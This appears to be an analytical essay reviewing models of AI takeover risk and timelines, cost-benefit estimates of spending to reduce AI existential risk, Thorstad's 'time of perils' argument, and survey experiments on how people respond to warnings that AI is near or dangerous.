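Many comparisons of leverage count only how much someone can lower the risk of AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill point out that the benefit also depends on what humanity does if AI does not take over. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the fall in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. A footnote to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of their note, combines them:

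change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

*P* is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if we do, on a scale where a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The subscript *b* means without the planner's work, and *x* means with her best use of it. Suppose *P* starts at 70% and *K* at 0.20. Raising *P* to 71% adds 0.002 to the expected value, *P* × *K*, while raising *K* to 0.21 adds 0.007. When we expect a future without a takeover to fall far short of the best achievable, improving that future can matter more than making it slightly more likely.

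### The two authors' estimates

Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated *K* for each scenario. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, and multiplied the chances of getting past four obstacles. The first is extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything. The second is some other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. The third is that, even after careful reflection, too few people hold values that would lead to a near-best future. The fourth is that people settle on their values too early or suppress important ideas, or that groups fail to bargain with one another. They estimated each chance assuming that there has been no takeover and that humanity has passed the earlier obstacles.

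| Chance of getting past each obstacle | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
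| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead and the United States 85%. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China leads and 22% if the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. For later dates, she considers a coup in the United States less likely but Chinese leadership more likely, so she gives 2035 better odds than the earliest or latest date.

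Taylor's products are three to five times MacAskill's, mostly because he thinks good enough values are much rarer. This hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends on the ratio between each person's own products. A future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much under the 2035 timeline as under the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates (0.27 / 0.21), and about 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's (0.068 / 0.044).

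If the 2027 and 2035 timelines are equally likely, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point under the 2035 timeline should work on the 2027 timeline only if she could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points, using Taylor's ratio, or 1.54 points, using MacAskill's. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she needs about 2.6 or 3.1 points.

On Taylor's published figures, acting on 2045 instead of 2035 would require a 93% larger reduction in risk. On MacAskill's, it would require a 58% larger one. Taylor's figure should be about 75%, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. She should still rank 2035 first and 2045 last.

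### Why workers and funders get different advice

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass the test for 2027. Under a short timeline, such people are scarce and nobody has time to train many more, so a person who already understands the problem and knows the decision-makers can make an unusually large difference.

Money is harder to use quickly. The authors doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because new organisations need to hire and train staff. With a later timeline, funders can expand projects gradually. They may also get a long period in which they can pay for AI researchers of about human ability, running as many copies as they can afford. The authors therefore suggest that funders focus on dates nearer 2035.

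A funder can divide her money between timelines. Suppose she has $100 million, but good projects could absorb only $20 million of it before the end of 2027. Suppose also that each million spent on those projects lowers takeover risk twice as much as a million spent under the 2035 timeline. If she thinks the two dates are equally likely, the first $20 million passes even MacAskill's test and should go to the early projects. The other $80 million has no good use under the 2027 timeline, so she loses nothing under that timeline by saving it for the 2035 one.

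Taylor and MacAskill tentatively advise people working to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, to focus on timelines around 2045, because they think humanity is likelier to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. They don't know whether such people could improve the future more by then. The field would understand more, but safety researchers might lose their close links with leading companies, especially if a government took over AI development or China moved ahead. Greenblatt calls this case for later timelines the counterargument he has most sympathy for. He doubts that a large share of effort should go to this kind of work, or that it has more leverage on later timelines, but he is very uncertain.

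### How easily the numbers could flip

Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future ahead. They at first expected longer timelines to produce better futures, but became unsure after accounting for China's growing chance of leading. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

The table supports their warning. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two obstacles. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last one. If Taylor had given those obstacles the same chances in 2027 as in 2035, changing one figure by eight percentage points and the other by five, her gap would have shrunk from about 30% to 4%. Equalizing MacAskill's figures in the same way would cut his gap to about 6%. Few people could defend a five-point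 difference between estimates of how well humanity will reflect on its values after a technological upheaval.

A planner can still use guesses this loose to notice what she has left out and to work out how large a difference in risk reduction would change her decision. She can't use them to determine which date has more leverage when the answer depends on a few percentage points. The advice to workers and funders is even looser, since Taylor and MacAskill didn't estimate how much either group could lower takeover risk under any timeline.

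These estimates don't refute a fatalist, because Cotton-Barratt uses a logarithm, which implies that extra work always helps a little, and Taylor and MacAskill's figures describe only what happens if there is no takeover. Someone convinced that nobody can lower takeover risk by the end of 2027 would multiply Taylor and MacAskill's figures by zero, and would need the arguments about serial work and thresholds to justify doing so.

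### Delaney's list and the replies

Delaney, who commented on a draft of Forethought's note, leans slightly the other way, towards short timelines. Besides neglectedness, predictability and firefighting, he cites option value. People can turn to long-term plans later if AI is slower than expected, but they can't recover lost time if it is faster. He admits that this argument fails for projects such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

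Several of his reasons for focusing on longer timelines depend on the person or the moment. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later. Some work has to be done in sequence. The Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, so advocates may do better under a later government. He also thinks more preparation may make the best futures easier to reach, though he shares Forethought's worry about autocracies.

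He finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. But he thinks employees of leading AI companies and people in key government posts should plan for much earlier dates than high-school students, even if they all make the same forecast.

A reader asked him for a table of specific actions and dates, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, so that people could spot actions that do well at every date. Another reader, commenting on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum copy of Forethought's note, thought that the community gives medium and long timelines far too little priority, perhaps because of social pressures. *Enough about AI timelines* makes the broader objection that a plan which depends on every small change in the forecasts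 is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay suggested changing the date AI arrives, an option that all these calculations leave out. The commenter thought that people hedge badly against early arrival because much of their research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be time to use it. The commenter's best answer to short timelines was to pause AI development. Forethought's figures seem to support this, since a future without a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more under the 2035 timeline than under the 2027 one.

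A pause might not deliver all of that gain. Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress after a late arrival partly because AI would arrive late only if it were hard to improve. Delaying AI that is easy to improve would give governments more time to prepare, but it wouldn't make the technology harder to improve once the pause ended.

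## Models of how much to spend when risk is high and time is short

Estimates of leverage help a planner choose which date to prepare for, but not how much of a country's income to spend. Economists have begun to model the spending decision. The best-known attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by Charles Jones of Stanford University (Jones 2025), starts from the value of about $10 million that American regulators already place on each death a safety rule prevents. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. If the danger might arrive at any time in the next two decades, the country could spread the spending over that period, at about 5% of GDP a year.

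Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while people stayed at home to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He claims only that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, not that this was the right amount to give up.

None of this counts future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending against catastrophes, even without considering the distant future. But the $100,000 figure is what it would be worth paying to avoid the risk with certainty, and no spending can guarantee that. Jones therefore needs to model what the money would achieve.

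### The choice in Jones's model

A typical person has an income and divides it between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk, *x*. After *T* years, AI either causes extinction or it doesn't, and the danger is then over. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here *u* is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after she spends *x*, and *V* is the value of the rest of her life if she survives. β discounts *V* because it comes later. Each extra dollar spent on mitigation reduces her consumption and slightly raises her chance of survival. She should spend until the loss from one more dollar equals the gain.

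Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Jones sets δ₀, the risk with no spending, at 1%. He sets φ, the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, at a half, so half a percentage point remains however much anyone spends. The speed at which spending reduces the removable risk is α. To set it, he asks what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem, and his baseline answer is a half. One year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second would cut it to 0.625%. He sets *T* at ten years.

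A strict fatalist can accept every other part of this model and set the share of risk that spending can remove to zero. Someone who thinks the work is merely slow or difficult would instead choose a low value for how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk.

Jones's draft of March 2025 gives these results:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
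| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Five years left | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Twenty years left | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In these results, a shorter deadline raises annual spending but lowers total spending. Spending 16.9% of GDP a year for five years adds up to about 0.85 of a year's GDP, while spending 10.2% a year for twenty years adds up to about two years' GDP, so people with twenty years end up safer.

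Because every input is uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. For example, he varied the starting risk between 0% and 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove between 0% and 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

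Jones gave the same averages in slides from August 2025, and Gilson (2026) repeated them in an article for Stanford's business school. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

### Why the percentages are too high

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Jones treats a person's annual income as equal to average consumption, about $56,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. That spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At the draft's own value of $10 million per life, a cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000, less than half of what the person would pay for it.

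The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures income in ten-year periods when he calculates how far spending lowers the risk, but in single years when he values a life at 180 times annual consumption. In ten-year periods, the multiple should be 18. His equation therefore includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

If the value of life is divided by ten, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, because the first dollar of mitigation buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival after Jones's adjustments for age and delay. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. With a ten-year deadline, each spending percentage in the draft corresponds to a risk ten times higher than the one listed beside it, so spending 8.3% of GDP corresponds to a starting risk of 5%, and 15.8% to a risk of 10%.

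With this correction, the claim about most simulations no longer holds. The risk never exceeds 2% in Jones's main runs, so with the other inputs at their baseline values, it would be below the new threshold in all of them. The optimal amount to spend would therefore be zero in most runs.

Heavy spending is still justified for people who think the risk is high. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those were the chances of extinction within ten years, they would justify spending 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP a year, respectively. But the survey's definition also included a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive. If future generations are given the modest weight used in Jones's draft, even a 1% risk justifies spending a few per cent of GDP.

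Smaller sums are easier to defend. Jones offers a rough formula in which the best spending per person is the starting risk, times the value of a life, times the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He suggests that this last number is at least 0.01. With 0.01, a starting risk of 1% and a life valued at $10 million, the formula gives $1,000. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares that $1,000 with the baseline answer of about 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000, and puts question marks over the 0.01. If 340 million Americans each paid $1,000 once, the total would be $340 billion, or $34 billion a year for ten years.

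Jones ended his August slides with a figure of $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of GDP, which he called straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost each American about $2,900. To be worth the money, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. Jones's baseline function gives a reduction of only about 0.01 points, so the spending would have to be almost three times as effective as he assumes. That might be true in a field that has had little money so far, but showing it would require evidence about particular projects, which his model doesn't contain.

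### When a shorter deadline means spending more

Correcting the units strengthens Jones's finding about deadlines. If the starting risk is 10% and his other assumptions hold, the best level of spending is about 6% of GDP a year with twenty years left, 16% with ten, and 28% with five. On these numbers, someone who learns that AI will arrive sooner should want the country to spend much more each year.

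But these figures assume that spending equal to a year's GDP would remove as much risk over five years as over twenty. If safety work has to happen in sequence, as some argue, it would remove less over five. Suppose the country has five years left and faces a 10% risk. The best spending is 28% of GDP a year if a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, about 16% if it would remove a fifth, and zero if it would remove less than an eighth.

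Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 10% and that five years remain, yet one should want to spend more than a quarter of national income and the other nothing, only because they disagree about how far spending can speed up the work. The person who would spend nothing need not be a fatalist, since she may think that money would lower the risk, but by too little to justify the cost.

Jones's function also assumes that extra money never does harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his paper, asked how much risk each dollar was supposed to remove. The commenter noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year might also make it worse. If that is a serious possibility, a government should start small and expand the programme as it learns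 which projects help.

Economists sometimes deal with this kind of doubt through ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the option that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. Lashkari suggests adding it to Jones's model. This could easily reduce spending, even though it sounds like a reason to spend more. If the worst plausible assumption is that the risk is high and nothing can reduce it, a planner who considers only that case would see spending as pure waste. The planner would then act like a fatalist despite believing that effort will probably help.

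### Paying for safety by slowing down

Lashkari also doubts that a government can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. Slowing development also costs money, since it delays the benefits of AI.

Jones (2024) modeled what one-off chance of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10% a year. In the model, people whose satisfaction rises by the same amount with each doubling of consumption should accept a 33% chance, while those who gain less from extra consumption should accept 2% or lower. If AI would also halve death rates, even quite cautious people should accept about 25%, because they face death from disease anyway.

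Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that transformative AI would raise growth to 30% a year and consider a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and discounts the future by 3% a year. When the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment AI takes over, the planner should allow the technology only if that risk is below 0.28%. They also find that even at a risk of about 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate it.

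Their 10%, like Jones's $100,000, is a price for complete safety. They compare a world with risky AI to one where a good outcome is certain, so they don't need to say how effective safety work is. A fatalist could agree that safety is worth 10% of consumption and still offer nothing, because she doesn't believe anybody can provide it.

### What governments have paid to stop asteroids

Jones models a typical person who acts for the whole country, but Jones doesn't say who would collect or spend the money. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, looks at how much governments actually pay to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone. Its example is asteroids. In 2022 NASA showed it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

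Chevalier estimates that an asteroid had about a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it, and guesses that NASA's work has halved that chance. Over ten years, this saves about 4,000 American lives on average. The work cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, or roughly $750,000 per life saved. Jones values the life of someone ten years from now at $7.5 million. Chevalier notes that her cost per life would be higher if extra spending achieved less than the first dollars, or if NASA had expected its test to do less than it did.

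Deflecting an asteroid is a fairly well-understood task, so hopelessness can't explain this low spending. Public indifference can't explain it either, because in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or may not think of extinction as the sum of many individual deaths.

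Chevalier also points to free-riding. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone else, whether or not they pay. If a safety programme brought the world $3 of benefit for every dollar spent, a country with 5% of the world's population would get only about 15 cents of that. It would have a reason to let others pay even if it were sure the programme worked. Chevalier thinks the problem could be worse for AI than for asteroids, because one country's restraint might encourage others to race ahead for the profits. Free-riding may therefore lead a government to spend nothing on AI risk even if it is neither fatalistic nor complacent.

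### Why a higher risk can make safety work less valuable

Jones can leave out future generations because he assumes that survivors of the AI transition are safe. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) considers what happens if the danger continues, and argues that people who think humanity faces a high risk in every century have less reason to reduce it than they suppose.

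His starting model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same existential risk, *r*, and he treats existential risk simply as the risk of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of all these chances multiplied by *v*:

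v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Anyone who survives it gets this century, worth *v*, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

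fr × v/r = fv

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is 0.1*v*. Cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.02 percentage points, but survival is worth 500*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only *v*.

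If a cut in risk is a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher, so pessimism lowers its value. A one-point cut is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% a century but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%, because at the higher risk humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much from it.

Thorstad tests several changes to the model that might make safety work valuable even when risk is high. If each century is better than the last, safety work is worth more, but its value also falls more steeply as risk rises. When value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 20% and 50*v* at 0.2%. When value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5*v* and almost 50,000*v*. Even a permanent one-tenth cut in every century's risk is worth only about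 0.56*v* when the risk starts at 20%.

The "low reward" is low only compared with the astronomical figures Thorstad argues against. In his simplest model, a project that cuts this century's risk by one-millionth of its present level is worth a millionth of a century of human existence, or 800,000 years of life for a population of eight billion. If the project costs $100 million, that is $125 per year of life. Jones's $10 million for a person with 40 years left comes to $250,000 per year of life. Thorstad's model therefore doesn't support fatalism, though it weakens the claim that preventing extinction must come before everything else.

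### When the danger is only temporary

Assuming a time of perils changes Thorstad's answer the most. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and then falls permanently to 0.1% a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors now get this century plus a future worth 999*v*, or 1,000*v* in total. The cut is therefore worth 2% of 1,000*v*, or 20*v*, which is 200 times its value in the simple model.

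If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, humanity has to get through nine more after this one, and it has only a 13% chance of doing so. The same cut is then worth about 2.8*v*. For a period of *N* centuries, Thorstad's formula is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_safe

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and can never exceed *v*. The second is the chance of reaching a safe future worth *V_safe*. At 20% risk, the one-tenth cut is worth 16*v* if the danger lasts two centuries, 8.3*v* if it lasts five, and 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. A high value also requires the later period to be very safe. If the risk falls only to 1% a century, the two-century figure drops from 16*v* to 1.6*v*.

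Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if she survives. She should do a lot to stay alive until Monday. But if she faced the same daily danger for a whole year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did this weekend, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

If the arrival of AI is the main danger and will be over in a few years, its nearness is part of what makes effort to reduce the risk valuable. A belief that one deadly technology will follow another for centuries would be a better reason for resignation than a short AI timeline.

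The formula also shows when a higher estimate of risk stops strengthening the case for spending. For a fixed fractional cut in risk, the second part is largest when the risk per century is 1/*N*. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk always makes the cut more valuable. If it lasts ten, the value peaks at a risk of 10% a century and declines above that, because later dangers will probably destroy whatever this century's work saved.

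Vanderbilt University, where Thorstad teaches, concludes from his paper that people who want more work on existential risk should stop trying to convince others that the risk is high, because doing so helps their opponents. This advice depends on the danger lasting a long time, so it would be bad advice for someone who expects a single dangerous transition. It also assumes that people's reasoning matches the model, which only experiments could establish.

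### Doubts about the time of perils

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short dangerous period is weak. Pessimists usually blame new technology for today's risk, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. They therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall by a factor of a hundred or more.

Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to manage its powers. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to a young person, and suggests that it may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad asks how much these virtues could achieve. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so even if all countries merged into one, its government would have at most twenty times as many citizens to protect. That would be a real improvement, but he thinks the pessimist needs a far larger one. He also doubts that voters would keep in office a government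 much more patient than they are.

An economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner impresses him more. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. The risk could rise at first and then fall towards zero. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later suggested that faster growth might be safer, because it would bring humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

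Thorstad objects that consumption is the source of the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases and rogue AI, come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's model also describes a society that spends its money as well as possible, and Chevalier's asteroid figures are a reason to doubt that real governments come close.

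Settling other planets is another possible way out of the dangerous period. It would protect people against some disasters, but according to *Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad thinks it would probably do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

Thorstad leaves out one argument that matters most for people with short timelines, saying it is too complicated to settle in his paper. The argument is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance if a single power used it to control every other danger. People who expect this think the dangerous period could last only years. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space travel don't apply to this argument, but it has its own difficulties, since AI that never tries to take over could still help many different people build weapons.

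A person can take those doubts seriously and still give the time of perils a lot of weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will end this century and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. The one-tenth cut is then worth 10% of 20*v* plus 90% of 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*. That is a tenth of what a believer would calculate, but about twenty times the value in the simple model. Her answer would come close to the simple model's only if she were almost certain that no short time of perils exists.

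### Whether to spend now or save

Jones's typical person spends the same share of her income every year until the deadline. A foundation has more choice, because it can invest its money and spend it later. The risk of saving is that AI may arrive first. A year's delay multiplies the value of a dollar by

(1 + return) × (1 − chance AI arrives that year) × (effect of a dollar next year / effect of a dollar now)

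If the result is below 1, the foundation should spend the dollar now. Suppose the foundation earns 5% a year after inflation and a dollar would achieve the same next year as today. With a 10% chance of AI arriving during the year, the result is 0.945, so waiting loses more than 5% of the money's value. With a 3% chance, the result is about 1.02 and waiting is slightly better. Spending now and waiting are equally good when the yearly chance is about 4.8%. If that chance stayed constant, the median arrival date would be 14 years away.

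A foundation also has to decide how quickly to spend, because few problems can absorb its entire fortune in one year. If each doubling of a year's budget buys the same extra amount of useful work, and the yearly chance of AI arriving stays constant, the best plan is to spend a share of the remaining money each year equal to that chance. A foundation that puts the chance at 3% should spend 3% of its fund a year, and one that puts it at 20% should spend 20%. Under these assumptions, the rate of return on the fund doesn't affect the share. Expecting AI sooner is therefore a reason to spend faster in this model, rather than to give up.

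The last factor in the formula, the change in what a dollar achieves, could easily outweigh the others. If waiting ten years made a piece of research ten times as useful, it would be right to wait as long as the chance that AI had not arrived by then was above 10%. Ord guessed at roughly this gain in 2014 for distant threats, but if AI is already close, much of it has already happened.

Ord makes the opposite judgement about work that builds or steers a field, which suggests that a foundation with a long timeline should fund training and exploratory work first and save some money for specific research. If only a few years are left, the foundation has less reason to train people who will finish too late and more reason to pay experienced researchers to work on the systems companies are building now.

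Information also improves with time. Lashkari notes that Jones models a single decision made all at once, while real governments will learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. That favours keeping some money in reserve for problems that nobody has noticed yet. But it is a poor reason to delay research whose steps must happen in sequence, because if a foundation waits three years to start a six-year project, the interest it earns can't make up the lost time.

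## Experiments that told people AI is near or dangerous

None of these models can predict how people react when they hear that AI is near. The closest thing to a direct test is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (The Journal of Politics, 2025), an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts thought AI could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group was given no date.

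Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and public money for retraining. In general, earlier dates made people neither more worried nor more supportive of these policies, even though psychologists have suggested that people think about near events more concretely than distant ones, which might have made the threat feel more real. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found that these participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group but held similar policy views.

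*People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from UC Merced's press office, gives two accounts of the result on worry. It opens by reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later reports that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more believable. The researchers' abstract contradicts the first account and is compatible with the second. But the second account doesn't show that distant AI frightens people more than imminent AI, because all three dates may have raised worry by similar small amounts, even if only the 2060 group's increase was statistically significant.

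### Neither despair nor mobilisation

On average, readers of the 2026 text became neither more nor less keen on limiting automation. This counts against both the prediction that short timelines make people fatalistic and the prediction that they spur people to act. Opposite reactions could still have cancelled out, with some readers giving up and others demanding action.

The experiment was also about jobs, and policy can compensate people for losing a job but not for extinction. A worker who thinks nobody can stop automation still has good reason to want a basic income or retraining, because she will need money to live on afterwards. Of the three policies, only limits on automation would prevent the loss, so only that question comes close to testing fatalism.

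A bigger problem is that the texts may have changed few people's timelines. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and participants changed their own forecasts only a little. If the 2026 text convinced one reader in ten, and support for limits on automation fell by 30 percentage points among those readers, support in the whole group would fall by only three points. With about 610 people in each group and support near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two groups more than a quarter of the time. The claim about fatalism concerns people who believe the forecast, and the experiment could have missed a strong reaction among the few participants who did.

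The date may not explain why policy views didn't change. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments in which Zhang raised people's awareness of workplace automation and found no increase in support for policies to prepare workers for it. In both projects, people could learn about a threat without wanting the government to do anything new, even though in the later one they became more concerned about it.

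### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

Johanna Roniger tested how people respond to warnings of an AI catastrophe for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, three of which read an article about AI. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it or it got out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

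The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, then the mixed article, then the hope article. Of the fear article's readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read no article. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about 27 people and six people. Readers found the fear article less credible than the other two, so it might have raised estimates further if they had believed it more readily.

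Roniger then asked about two policies. The first was a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the US agency that approves drugs. Readers of all three articles supported it more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The second policy was a six-month pause in some AI development, and the fear article had the strongest effect on support for it. People who felt more fear while reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to. Older people and women also supported the pause more.

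These results are evidence against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them give up. Readers of the fear article wanted a pause more than anybody else did. They also said they were more likely to read up on the risks and talk about them in the next six months, although this effect was fairly small and also appeared among readers of the hope article. However, the fear article didn't say that the catastrophe was close, and it left open whether anything could stop it. Psychological theories of fear predict resignation mainly when people think that no action would help.

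Roniger's results on regulation bear more directly on tractability. People who were more afraid supported the agency more, but the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. That belief helps explain why the hope article did so well even though it frightened people less. Hope apparently affected support for the two policies differently. A reader who learns that people are making progress on the risk may conclude that regulation is worth having and that a pause is unnecessary.

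The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles. Roniger assigned the articles at random, but she couldn't assign people's beliefs about regulation, which she measured after they had read the articles. Some people may have called an agency effective because they already wanted one. To find out whether the belief causes the support, a researcher would have to give everyone the same description of the danger and vary only what they read about whether regulation works.

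Roniger asks readers to interpret the results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to do it. She says she tested too many things without strong hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness, added that she used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles might explain the results.

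### An audience that came to hear about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave before and after an hour-long event, held at Harvard in March 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a talk about it. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

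On average, those 89 people raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The share who agreed at all hardly changed, from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone had agreed at the start.

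There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge that some people may have felt this pressure and that the audience had chosen to attend. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

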